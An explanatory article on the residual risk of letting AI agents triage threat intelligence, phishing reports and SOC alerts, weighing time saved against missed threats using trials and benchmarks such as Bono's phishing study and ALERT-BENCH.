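# The risk security analysts accept when AI agents triage threat intelligence

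## What threat intelligence triage is and what an agent does in it

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure that organisations use to decide what to defend against. Security companies, government agencies, industry groups and individual researchers publish it, mostly as written reports and feeds of indicators. An indicator is a technical trace of an attack. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards body NIST, lists typical indicators, including the internet address of a server that controls infected machines, a suspicious domain name, the subject line of a malicious email, and the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. Under the guide's definition, indicators become intelligence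 only once someone has analysed or enriched them enough to give context for a decision.

Threat intelligence usually goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates signs of attack. The SOC often receives more than it can read. Johnson and colleagues warned in 2016 that high-volume exchanges could overwhelm an organisation, and Adobe's *Building an agentic AI-powered threat intelligence platform*, the company's account of its own system, describes continuous monitoring of dozens of sources. Each item therefore first goes through triage, a quick decision about whether to close it or escalate it for fuller investigation, and how urgently. Escalation passes the item to a person. If it is closed as harmless or irrelevant, usually nobody looks at it again.

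Triage can make two kinds of error. A missed threat, or false negative, is a real threat that triage closed as harmless. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless item that the SOC treated as a threat. Recall is the share of real threats that triage catches. If 100 real threats arrive and triage escalates 97 of them to a person, recall is 97% and three are missed. Precision is the share of escalated items that are real threats. Neither measure means much alone, because a system that escalates everything has perfect recall but doesn't reduce analysts' work.

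No triage catches every threat, whether people or AI agents do it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the chosen safeguards are in place (following NIST's glossary entry *residual risk*). Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to carry a stated residual risk. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), from the body that sets internet standards, treats it as ordinary practice for organisations to weigh each threat they have identified and then either mitigate or accept it.

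### One report, step by step

An agent is a system built on a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to read and write it). It works through a task in several steps, choosing each step itself, using tools such as log searches, and keeping track of what it has found so far. Many security products call a language model without being agents. Computer Weekly's *Answers to key questions about AI in IT security*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gives the example of a feature that writes an incident summary, which may take only a single call to a model.

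In a hypothetical case, a hospital group's SOC receives a new report from a security vendor it subscribes to. The report describes criminals who break into freight companies with fake invoices and then encrypt their files for ransom. Its twelve pages list nine domains, four internet addresses and six file hashes.

A connector, which is ordinary code, checks the vendor's feed every few minutes, stores the text and starts the agent. The model doesn't control any of these steps.

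The model first has to separate the indicators in the report from everything else there, such as the vendor's own web address, a legitimate file-sharing site that the criminals abused, and other technical-looking strings. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, a test drawn from intelligence analysts' daily work, a model presented a commit ID, which labels one version of some source code, as a file hash (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). A full commit ID has the same form as one common type of hash, so a simple format check would not have caught the error. Missing a real indicator is worse for security, because that indicator never reaches the search. The report also comes from outside, so an attacker who gets text into it may be able to steer the agent (prompt injection).

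The next step is to search the hospital's logs, which it keeps in a security information and event management (SIEM) system. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) describes a SIEM as a product that collects, aggregates and correlates log data. Designs vary a good deal in how much freedom they give the model at this step. Adobe's seems to give it very little. The model extracts the indicators, and set workflows then search email, cloud, login and device records in parallel. A freer agent chooses which indicators to look up, which logs to search and how many weeks back to go, and it decides when it has searched enough.

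The agent may search for more than indicators. Paine ranks the traces of an attack by how hard they are for an attacker to change. An attacker can change a hash by recompiling one file, but a domain or an address is somewhat harder to change, and a habitual way of working is much harder. The traces that are harder to change are also vaguer, so searches for them raise more false alarms. An agent that has read all twelve pages could look for the nineteen listed indicators and also for a habit, such as sending an invoice attachment that starts a script. Whether it does is again left to the model.

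In this case the agent searches ninety days of network records for the indicators and finds one match. A computer at a reception desk contacted one of the four internet addresses six weeks ago.

The model now has to judge relevance, which the match alone does not settle. This is its largest choice, and usually nobody has written down a rule for it. An address is strong evidence when the attacker owns the server behind it, as Paine explains, weaker when a cloud provider keeps reassigning the address to new customers, and weaker still when the attacker has hijacked a legitimate website that people still use. The other eighteen indicators matched nothing, but that is only slight reassurance because criminals replace them. The model also has to weigh whether freight companies send the hospital invoices, whether that computer can reach patient records, and whether anyone there had a normal reason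 to visit the site.

The agent then writes its reasons: the address belongs to a shared hosting provider, no other indicator matched, and the campaign targets freight companies. Because the model chooses which facts to include, a reviewer would want to compare its explanation with the record of searches, which ordinary code can keep. Finally, the model chooses whether to close the item or escalate it, and in this case it closes it.

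Those reasons are sensible, and a competent analyst at the end of a shift might have written the same ones. If the criminals did control the address six weeks ago, though, the computer at the reception desk may still be theirs, and the closure has removed the likeliest occasion for anyone to find out. (Adobe's system softens this a little: it searches again later for indicators that at first matched nothing.)

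Before agents, SOCs automated such work with scripted playbooks, run on platforms called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). SecurityWeek, reporting on guidance from American and Australian agencies, describes these platforms as applying predefined playbooks that determine automatic actions. The hospital's playbook might have looked up every indicator in thirty days of logs, opened a ticket for any match, and closed the item if there was none. It could not have read the vendor's prose, so a person or a structured feed would have had to supply the indicators. It would also have missed the six-week-old connection. But anyone could have seen that gap in advance by reading the script, and the script would have given the same result every time.

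A team that uses an agent gets a wider search but loses that foreknowledge. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small trial in which fixed rules caught three-quarters of the real threats in a queue and an agent caught all of them, with no false alarms from either. The queue held six synthetic alerts, so the trial illustrates the difference but is far too small to measure it. The Forrester analyst in Computer Weekly considers consistent accuracy an unsolved problem for agents in general, because the same system can behave differently from one run to the next.

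### Intelligence, alerts and reported emails

SOCs triage other streams too, and a result about one of them does not automatically hold for another.

| Stream | What arrives | What triage has to settle | How the SOC can learn the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Reports and indicators from outside | Does this threat concern us? | Often it cannot |
| Alerts | Signals from detectors on the organisation's own systems | Is this activity an attack? | By investigating the machine or account |
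| Reported phishing | Emails that employees flag as suspicious | Is this email malicious? | By examining the sender, links and attachments |

Most of the measured evidence on agents concerns alerts and reported emails, and the last column probably explains much of this. For example, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded logs from an attack scenario. The recording came with notes on which events belonged to the attack, so they could label 1,247 alerts as attack-related (225) or benign (1,022) and score agents against those labels. No comparable recording exists for a year's worth of vendor reports.

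Some of what researchers learn from alerts should still apply to intelligence. Both streams are large, and little in them matters. Tsegai and colleagues put the load on analysts at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises. In both streams, missing a real threat can do far more harm than raising a false alarm. A closed alert may get no further review, and in the workflow that Chen and colleagues describe, a rejected article leaves the process.

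Chen and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, also come closest to measuring intelligence triage directly. Experts labelled 488 articles, and four models had to accept the ones worth pursuing. The models accepted 91% to 100% of the articles the experts wanted (recall), but only 27% to 40% of the articles they accepted were ones the experts wanted (precision). Those rates imply that about 99 of the 488 articles were worth pursuing. GPT-4o, reading full articles, accepted all 99, but it accepted about 326 articles in total, which would have left analysts two-thirds of the set to read. The o3-mini model, reading short descriptions, accepted about 226 and missed nine that the experts wanted. Both models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The tradeoff between giving analysts less to read and missing more relevant articles is more likely to persist.

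Whether a report matters depends on who receives it, so triaging one doesn't have a right answer in the same sense as deciding whether a login was part of an attack, which is a question of fact even when it is hard to settle. *Towards Effective Identification of Attack Techniques in Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports* (2025) repeats a list of what makes intelligence usable. First, it should be relevant, meaning that it applies to the recipient's own area of responsibility. It should also be recent, accurate, complete and in a format that the recipient's systems can process. A haulage firm could be right to escalate the freight report urgently, and a hospital could be right to close it.

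An agent therefore needs to know a lot about the organisation it works for. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a system that combined public vulnerability databases with an organisation's own knowledge base, and reports that relevance fell by 27% without the organisation's data. The figure is second-hand and comes from a single system, but a drop is unsurprising. Human analysts also rely on experience to judge what is relevant, even within a single report. In an example from *Time for aCTIon* (2023), a report on an attacker known as x4k also mentions the attacker's other activities, and the analyst has to decide whether to record them.

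Judging how serious a threat is isn't much easier than judging its relevance. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2026) tested freely downloadable models on 486 threat events from public sharing feeds, which experts had rated high, medium or low. Without special training, the models tended to overrate the danger. After training, the best model agreed with the experts 70% of the time, while a program that always answered "low" would have agreed 68% of the time. The trained model did clearly better on a score that weights the three levels equally, with 0.57 out of 1 against the program's 0.27. Wang and colleagues still consider the results too weak for practical use, and attribute the difficulty to the subjectivity of the judgement. Chen and colleagues similarly found that models matched experts' priority scores in 55 to 60% of cases. Some of the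 disagreement is surely model error, but some may arise because experts would also disagree with each other.

The answer doesn't usually become clear later, either. If the hospital closes the freight report and nothing seems to happen, the campaign may never have come near it, or the criminals may have got in using new domains without anyone noticing yet. The SOC can't tell these cases apart. The labels in Chen and colleagues' test record what an expert would have kept, which is a reasonable standard and perhaps the best available, but they don't record which threats later hurt anyone. A recall figure for intelligence triage therefore measures agreement with experts in practice, and a SOC that wants one for its own queue has to pay experts to read what the agent closed.

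An agent saves time only where people stop checking its decisions. What they have stopped checking may contain real threats.

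## Weighing the time saved against the checking given up

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured both the time saved and the threats missed in an experiment with professional analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious, closes the ones it classifies as harmless, and leaves the rest for analysts to read.

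### How the trial worked

Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts, most with less than three years' experience, and gave each 25 emails to label as malicious or harmless. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had judged 11 of the 93 malicious.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. A control group of 52 saw their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. Another 56 saw the emails flagged by the agent first, along with the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email. The remaining 59 saw their emails in the same order as the second group but didn't know that an agent had produced it.

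The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono had to invent some. To create a false clearance, Bono reversed the agent's verdict on a malicious email and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless one. For instance, Bono gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation for a real one. These explanations can be persuasive. In one that the paper reprints, the agent acknowledges that the sender is new and the domain's reputation is unknown, but says that neither matters when everything else looks legitimate.

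Every queue of 25 emails included one malicious email that the agent had cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. Its verdicts on the other four malicious and nineteen harmless emails were correct. The agent therefore had 80% recall and 80% precision, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct. Pay depended on both speed and accuracy, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless email.

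The analysts read all 25 emails, including those the real product would have closed. This let Bono see what people catch when they read those emails and calculate what a team would catch if it skipped them.

### Where the gain comes from

Bono calculates that analysts who read only what the agent flags find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without the agent. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails in the queue are malicious, as in the sample. If the agent has 80% recall and 80% precision, and 20% of emails are malicious, they find 3.1 times as many.

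Much of the gain follows from how few emails are malicious. When 12% are malicious, an analyst working through an unsorted queue opens eight or nine emails for each malicious one. If a perfect agent has removed the harmless emails, the analyst opens only one. When 30% are malicious, there is less harmless mail to skip, and the gain falls to between 2.0 and 2.6 times.

To work out where the gain came from, Bono used the analysts who had the agent's order but not its verdicts. About 83% came from putting flagged emails first and not reading those the agent called harmless, and the other 17% came from the verdicts and explanations. Analysts who saw the verdicts but still read all 25 emails took roughly as long as the control group. A team that buys such an agent but still reads everything should therefore expect to save little time.

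### What people miss when they see the verdict

The analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of those who saw the verdict also called the email malicious, compared with 48% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

But when the agent had wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time (about 26 of 56 analysts), compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent (about 9 of 52). This looks like over-reliance, which means agreeing with a machine's output without enough independent checking.

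The verdicts also reduced false alarms. Analysts who saw them correctly labelled 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 65% for the control group. So the control group caught more threats partly because it was more suspicious of everything. The standard statistic d′ measures how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. At these rates, it is about 1.3 without the verdict and 1.2 with it. The verdict seems to have made analysts much less willing to disagree with the agent, while barely changing how well they could recognise a threat.

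The scoring may explain some of this. With four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email, calling an email malicious raises the expected score only if the chance that it is malicious exceeds 20%. Analysts had just heard that 95% of the agent's harmless verdicts were correct, so they started from a 5% chance and needed fairly strong evidence to reach 20%. In a real SOC, a missed threat can be far more than four times as bad as a second look, so analysts there should object on much weaker evidence. The trial can't show whether they would do so with the verdict in front of them.

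### Whether to read the closures

Bono concludes that people should not reread the agent's closures. Analysts mostly agree with the agent when it judges something harmless, so rereading takes a lot of time and adds little protection. But the same results could support having people read closures with the verdict hidden, which Bono does not discuss.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent has 80% recall and 80% precision, as in the trial. It flags 120 emails, of which 96 are malicious, and closes the other 880, including the 24 malicious emails it missed.

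| What people do with the 880 closures | Threats still missed, out of 24 | Harmless emails that people call malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them unread | 24 | 0 |
| Read them with the verdict shown | About 11 | About 120 |
| Read them with the verdict hidden | About 4 | About 300 |

Bono is right that reading closures with the verdict shown is a poor use of analysts' time. They would read 880 emails to recover 13 threats, or one threat for every 68 emails. With the verdict hidden they would recover 20, or one for every 44, but someone would also have to deal with about 300 false alarms. Either option would use up most of the time the agent saved. But a team doesn't have to read every closure, and Bono's argument doesn't rule out reading some of them with the verdict hidden.

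A more accurate agent would close fewer threats by mistake, but those threats would be harder to find. At 95% recall and the same precision, it would close six threats, about one in every 140 closures, and people checking the closures may find it hard to stay suspicious for that long.

Bono also claims that leaving closures unread has no cost in protection, and the evidence for this is weaker. People can't catch threats that they never see, so the agent's recall sets an upper limit. With the less accurate agent, analysts who read only flagged emails would have caught 70% of threats, while the control group caught 79% by reading everything. In the example that is about 84 threats against 95. The gap shrinks to 4 percentage points after an adjustment for the analysts' experience, and it isn't statistically significant. But a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real gap of 4 points,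 and Bono had set out to ask whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either way. (With an agent that made no mistakes, recall rose to 88%.)

There are other reasons for caution. The author works for the company that sells the agent, and the analysts worked from screenshots and text files in an online survey, without their usual tools. Each analyst also saw only one false clearance, so the 29-point difference in missed threats is imprecise, with a standard 95% interval of about 12 to 46 points.

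The invented errors may matter more than any of this. The agent had recognised every malicious email that Bono turned into a false clearance, so these emails were probably easier to recognise than the ones agents actually miss. If people also tend to miss the emails that agents miss, analysts who can't see the verdict would miss more than 17%, and hiding it would recover fewer than 20 of the 24 threats. The trial also dealt only with phishing, where experts could usually determine the right answer. An agent's verdict might influence people more when they triage intelligence reports, where the question is often whether a threat matters to the organisation.

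### Time savings in daily use

Most figures for time saved outside of experiments come from companies that sell the tools. Elastic, which makes security software and uses it in its own SOC, reports that an investigation that used to take an analyst 30 minutes now takes under 3.

Elastic starts with ordinary database queries, which close alerts that match a known harmless pattern. One query checks whether an employee recently used a secure method to log in from the alert's internet address. An agent then assesses the remaining alerts using background from more than 20 data sources, and ordinary code closes any that the agent rates as false alarms with high confidence. This usually takes less than a minute. Specialised agents investigate the alerts that are still open, and a final agent reviews their findings. If the final agent is confident that an alert is false, the software closes that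 alert too. Analysts see closed alerts only if they go back and look for them.

The 30 minutes is an analyst's time on a complex alert, but the 3 minutes is only the software's running time, after which an analyst may still have to read the case and decide what to do. Closing alerts without an analyst ever opening them probably saves more time. Elastic gives the example of a team with 10,000 alerts a month whose first agent closes 5,000 of them. If each would have taken an analyst 15 minutes, Elastic's lower estimate, the team saves 1,250 hours a month, or the work of about eight people.

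It is harder to find out how many of those closures were wrong. Elastic acknowledges that its system can miss cases an analyst would catch. The system attaches a reason to every closure so that analysts can review it, but Elastic's account doesn't cover how often they do or what they find.

Other teams report more modest savings. In another vendor's survey, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), 72% of teams already using AI said they had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. Results varied widely by team, and 46% of teams that had built their own AI tools had since scrapped or replaced them.

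Most organisations don't yet use agents for this work. Flashpoint, a company that sells threat intelligence, published a survey on 13 October 2026 in which 25% of teams were using agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. 20% were running pilots, 35% were considering adoption within one to two years, and 20% had no plans to adopt them. IT-Online describes the 25% as organisations whose threat intelligence teams use agents in production. Neither outlet gives the number of respondents.

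One of Flashpoint's respondents said "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". But when Flashpoint asked what would justify buying an agent, 55% wanted proof that it saves time or lets analysts cover more, as IT-Online reports, and 35% wanted a pilot or similar trial first. A pilot can show time savings within weeks, but it will show missed threats only if someone rereads what the agent closed.

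Informal use of AI is much more common. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers 444 practitioners surveyed for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of these, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 40% of respondents used such tools outside their defined operations. Crowley (2026) also warns of confident, well-presented output that nobody has the expertise to challenge. An analyst who closes an alert because a chatbot called it harmless has also given up some checking, and the team may have no record of it.

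### What goes unread without an agent

Analysts also leave many alerts uninvestigated when they have no agent. Citing the 2025 SANS survey, Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. TandemTrace sponsored Fuchs's paper, which uses the company's AI platform as an illustration. According to a SANS Institute summary, spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. The baseline SOC in Crowley's 2025 survey has ten staff.

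Estimates of the share of alerts that go uninvestigated vary widely. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* reports 28%, from Prophet Security's survey of 250 professionals. SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs* gives 40%. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a study that found 63%, sponsored by Crogl, which, like Prophet Security, sells AI for security teams. Several of these figures come from companies with a product to sell, and the surveys covered different organisations, so a SOC would do better to count its own uninvestigated alerts.

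Some of those alerts turn out to matter. Expert Insights reports that 60% of respondents to Prophet Security's survey said an alert nobody investigated had later become a material incident. Because that is a share of respondents, it doesn't show how often an ignored alert leads to harm. Some teams also reduce the load by suppressing detection rules, so nobody assesses the alerts those rules would have raised. SecurityWeek reports that 57% of companies suppress rules and describes this as a conscious acceptance of unknown risk.

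Bono's control group caught 79% of threats, but those analysts read every email, so the figure is the wrong comparison for a team like that. If a team reads only half of the 1,000 emails in the example, in no particular order, it catches about 47 of the 120 threats. With the agent, it could read just the 120 flagged emails and catch about 84. At the trial's rates, a team working by hand would have to read roughly nine-tenths of its emails to catch as many threats as it would by using the agent and never reviewing the emails the agent closed.

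The agent would also leave this team time to review 380 more emails. If the team spent that time reviewing emails the agent had closed, with the agent's verdict hidden, it would catch about nine more threats but would also raise about 130 more false alarms.

These figures probably overstate the agent's advantage somewhat. Analysts who can't read everything usually try to read the worst items first, so a team that reads half its queue should catch more than 47 threats. The figures also don't account for misses that are related. An overloaded analyst may skip different emails on different days, but an agent may repeatedly clear the same kind of malicious email, and an attacker who finds one that gets through can send it to everyone.

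## Finding where the agent errs without an attacker

Bono invented the agent's mistakes in the phishing trial, but agents also make real mistakes, even when nobody is trying to fool them. An agent can reach the wrong verdict, reach different verdicts on the same item, or do things nobody asked it to do.

### Why agents close real attacks

The most detailed evidence on wrong verdicts comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues built from 1,247 replayed alerts. The agent receives one alert without its label, runs a limited number of searches of the surrounding logs through a SIEM, and then closes or escalates the alert.

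Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs, all with the same search tools and model (GPT-4.1, released in April 2025). Each design handled every alert once. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Design | How it works | Attacks missed, out of 225 | False alarms, out of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides in one pass | 91 | 1 |
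| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Reviews its own verdict and revises it | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Asks itself checking questions, then revises | 158 | 69 |

The simplest design, Direct-Prompt, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attacks, and the worst design missed 70.2%. The most elaborate design did less well than Direct-Prompt although it processed more than six times as much text per alert. Direct-Prompt also raised only one false alarm, so a team that judged it by what reached the analysts would have thought it excellent.

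Tsegai and colleagues then examined the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations to find out how the agents missed the attacks. One cause was that agents treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. But a search can also come back empty because the agent looked for the wrong name or the wrong hour.

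In 1,148 investigations across the five designs, the agent found no records and closed the alert. Of those alerts, 211 (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole queue, so closing alerts at random would have been wrong just as often.

These closures account for about a third of all the misses. Self-review added others. When Self-Refine reviewed its own work, it changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. False alarms rose from 8 to 65, and it caught six fewer attacks than before. In most of these changes, the agent had found no new records and was only reinterpreting what it had already read. Chain-of-Verification lost more attacks, catching 121 before it checked itself and only 67 afterwards.

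An agent should investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, because a closed alert usually gets no further review. None of the five designs required this. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most a quarter, and in four designs the agent had found fewer records before closing than before escalating.

### Making it harder to close an alert

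Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, which splits the work into four roles. A Strategist decides what to search for. Ordinary code runs the searches and adds every result, including the empty ones, to a record that later steps can't overwrite. The Strategist must then propose a verdict and cite its evidence. An Adversary sees the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or important gaps in the evidence. A Judge weighs both sides and either decides or sends the Strategist back for more, for up to three rounds.

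The Judge's rules require concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, they require either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing it. A search that finds nothing isn't enough by itself.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with the 18.0% that were attacks, and about 12 of its escalations were false alarms. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds.

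The argument between the roles seems to have contributed little to the fall in misses. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. This prevented false alarms but didn't catch any attacks the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same number as the full system, while processing about a fifth as much text.

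The Strategist's instructions are the more likely explanation. They state that missing an attack is far worse than escalating needlessly, and that when someone is scanning a system, the alert may be the only evidence. A team could add similar instructions to an agent it already has with almost no effort.

But those instructions suit this test unusually well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of web scanning, in which an attacker requests many addresses on a website to see what is there. Two detection rules for failed web requests also produced 220 of the attack alerts, and in this sample neither rule fired on anything harmless. A one-line script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught more attacks than AIDA, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known to write that script without seeing the answers. Still, much of the difficulty of triage lies in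 telling an attack from a harmless alert of the same type, and the agents rarely had to do that here.

AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two in which the attacker tried to gain administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the misses still matter. A SOC can often tolerate missing a web scan, since public websites receive them constantly, but it must catch an intruder who is already inside.

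Tsegai and colleagues also tested their own system, after using 170 other alerts from the same scenario to adjust its instructions. They then ran it unchanged on a second scenario with more varied attacks, where 20 of the 337 alerts were attacks and it caught 19. This is encouraging, but both scenarios come from the same collection of recordings, and with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could be nearly a quarter.

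In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) also divided triage among specialised agents, this time using alerts from companies' live systems. They report a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but give no separate figure for missed attacks. Several of them work for a security vendor.

The miss rates in ALERT-BENCH may not reflect current models, since GPT-4.1 is well over a year old. The causes of those misses will probably persist longer, and a team can look for them in its own agent's records by counting how many closures followed a search that returned nothing.

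### Misreading threat reports

An agent triaging threat intelligence can make mistakes while reading a report, before it reaches a verdict. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) pointed out in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* that earlier tests with impressive scores had used passages of about 20 to 100 words. They gave three models 350 real reports averaging about 3,000 words. Without worked examples or extra training, the models missed 10% to 13% of the vulnerabilities that the attackers had exploited and failed to name the right attacker in 11% to 13% of cases. When given an attacker's name and description, the models got its country of origin wrong 22% to 30% of the time.

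Those models date from 2024. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a test by Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, asked somewhat newer models multiple-choice questions about threat reports. Models that read the pages as images answered 43% to 53% of the questions correctly, and did 5 to 10 percentage points better when they had the text. The scoring was harsh because a question could have several right answers among as many as six options, and the model had to choose exactly the right set. A model that judged each of six options correctly 88% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 46% of such questions right.

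In October 2026, Qian's *From Unreliable to Usable* tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, on the reports that Mezzi and colleagues had used. Extracting too much had become a bigger problem than missing things. The two cheaper models that Qian mainly studied found 81% to 99% of the attackers, vulnerabilities and techniques in the answer key, but no more than about a third of what they extracted was in the key. One model listed an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report, though the key never had more than two for any report.

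Qian estimates that only 1.2% of the models' surplus had no basis in the report. About two-thirds was material the report mentioned only as background, such as a vulnerability from someone else's campaign. Another fifth belonged to the incident but was missing from the key, which lists only the main items, so it is hard to call those errors. Other language models did the labelling behind these percentages, and Qian has yet to check a sample with human experts.

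Confusing a report's background with its substance matters in triage because relevance often depends on the difference. Suppose the freight report had mentioned that a different group attacked hospitals with similar software three years ago. An agent that treated that attack as part of the current campaign would escalate the report for a bad reason, and its written explanation would quote a real sentence from it.

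Models can also extract too few indicators. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested them on detailed records of what malware had done on a machine, each with about 33 labelled indicators. The models returned about 10 values per record, and between half and three-quarters of those were right. They picked out values that looked malicious and missed ordinary-looking ones, such as files the malware had changed inside a legitimate program's folder. Simple matching rules found every labelled indicator, along with many harmless values. A team could therefore use rules to collect possible indicators and a model to sort them.

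Some errors are small enough to get past a reviewer. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model gave the correct number for an attack technique in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue, but the name of a different technique. An analyst who relied on the name would have looked for the wrong behaviour.

It would help if models were less confident when they were wrong. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The models in Qian's main test reported an average confidence of 80% or more, but only 5% to 32% of their answers matched the key. The overconfidence remained when Qian used the fuller labels, so gaps in the key don't explain it.

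Elastic's system, described earlier, closes alerts automatically when an agent reports high confidence that they are false alarms. Qian measured fact extraction, not verdicts on alerts, so the size of the error may be quite different for alerts. But before a team sets a threshold at 90% confidence, it should find out how often its agent is wrong above that level.

### Giving the agent more context

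Some verdicts are wrong because the agent lacks context that the company's analysts have. Elastic reports that its agents' verdicts went from 60% to 92% correct without a change of model. The agents now receive the instructions Elastic's engineers wrote for each detection rule, personnel data such as whether an employee has just joined or is about to leave, and the reasons analysts gave for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days.

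Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the reason the analyst chose when closing the case. The analyst has usually seen the agent's verdict by then. Analysts in Bono's trial missed far more threats when they could see a verdict from the agent that wrongly cleared the threat, so an analyst's agreement is weak evidence that the case was closed correctly.

The two percentages may not be fully comparable either. When the agents were wrong 40% of the time, Elastic's analysts stopped reading the summaries and largely judged cases on their own. Once the summaries improved, the analysts began to check them and close cases straight away. Elastic has since added a button that closes a case and marks the AI as correct in one click. Some of the rise could come from analysts agreeing more readily, but much of it is probably real, because the agents had so little information before.

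A single accuracy figure also can't show how many threats the agents missed. Elastic describes a detection rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that called all 50 alerts false positives would be 96% accurate on that rule but would miss both real threats.

Reusing old closures adds a further risk, because Elastic instructs the agent to treat the analyst's past closing reasons as true. If an analyst wrongly accepts one closure, that mistake becomes evidence for closing the next alert of the same kind.

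### Different verdicts on the same item

Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may not. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word (or piece of a word), and software picks one, usually with some randomness. That word is added to the text the model uses to compute the next one. In an agent, one different word can lead to a different search, different evidence and a different verdict.

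A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each word, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. The output can still vary. Providers often process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the software picks. Mezzi and colleagues repeated each task ten times at temperature zero with the same random seed, and the scores still varied. Their intervals were up to 2 percentage points wide for extracting facts from reports and up to 6 points wide for recalling facts about attackers.

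Repeating a single case many times is more useful than tracking an average score, which can stay steady while individual verdicts change. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) did this in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* with an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". They ran each model on the alert 100 times with logs from an attack on a web server and 100 times with harmless logs from the same server.

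| Model | Verdicts on attack logs (malicious / uncertain / benign) | Verdicts on harmless logs (malicious / uncertain / benign) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 14 / 85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 10 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 15 / 4 | 0 / 48 / 52 |

Gemma called the same attack harmless in 4 runs out of 100. A team that tried this case once before buying the agent would probably have missed this error. GPT-5-mini was perfectly consistent, but it never called the harmless logs harmless, so analysts would have had to look at everything. The models are small or old, and Eilertsen and colleagues used a single attack with a made-up alert. The percentages won't carry over to another agent, but a team can repeat the method on its own cases for a few dollars.

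Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer doesn't reliably prevent errors, because the model can make the same mistake every time. In ALERT-BENCH, the majority vote of three investigations missed more attacks than a single pass did. Qian asked each model the same question five times and ranked the answers by how often they recurred. Frequency was a good guide for vulnerabilities, where the top fifth of the ranking contained 96% of the correct answers. But for the names of attackers, 11 of the first 13 answers in the ranking were wrong.

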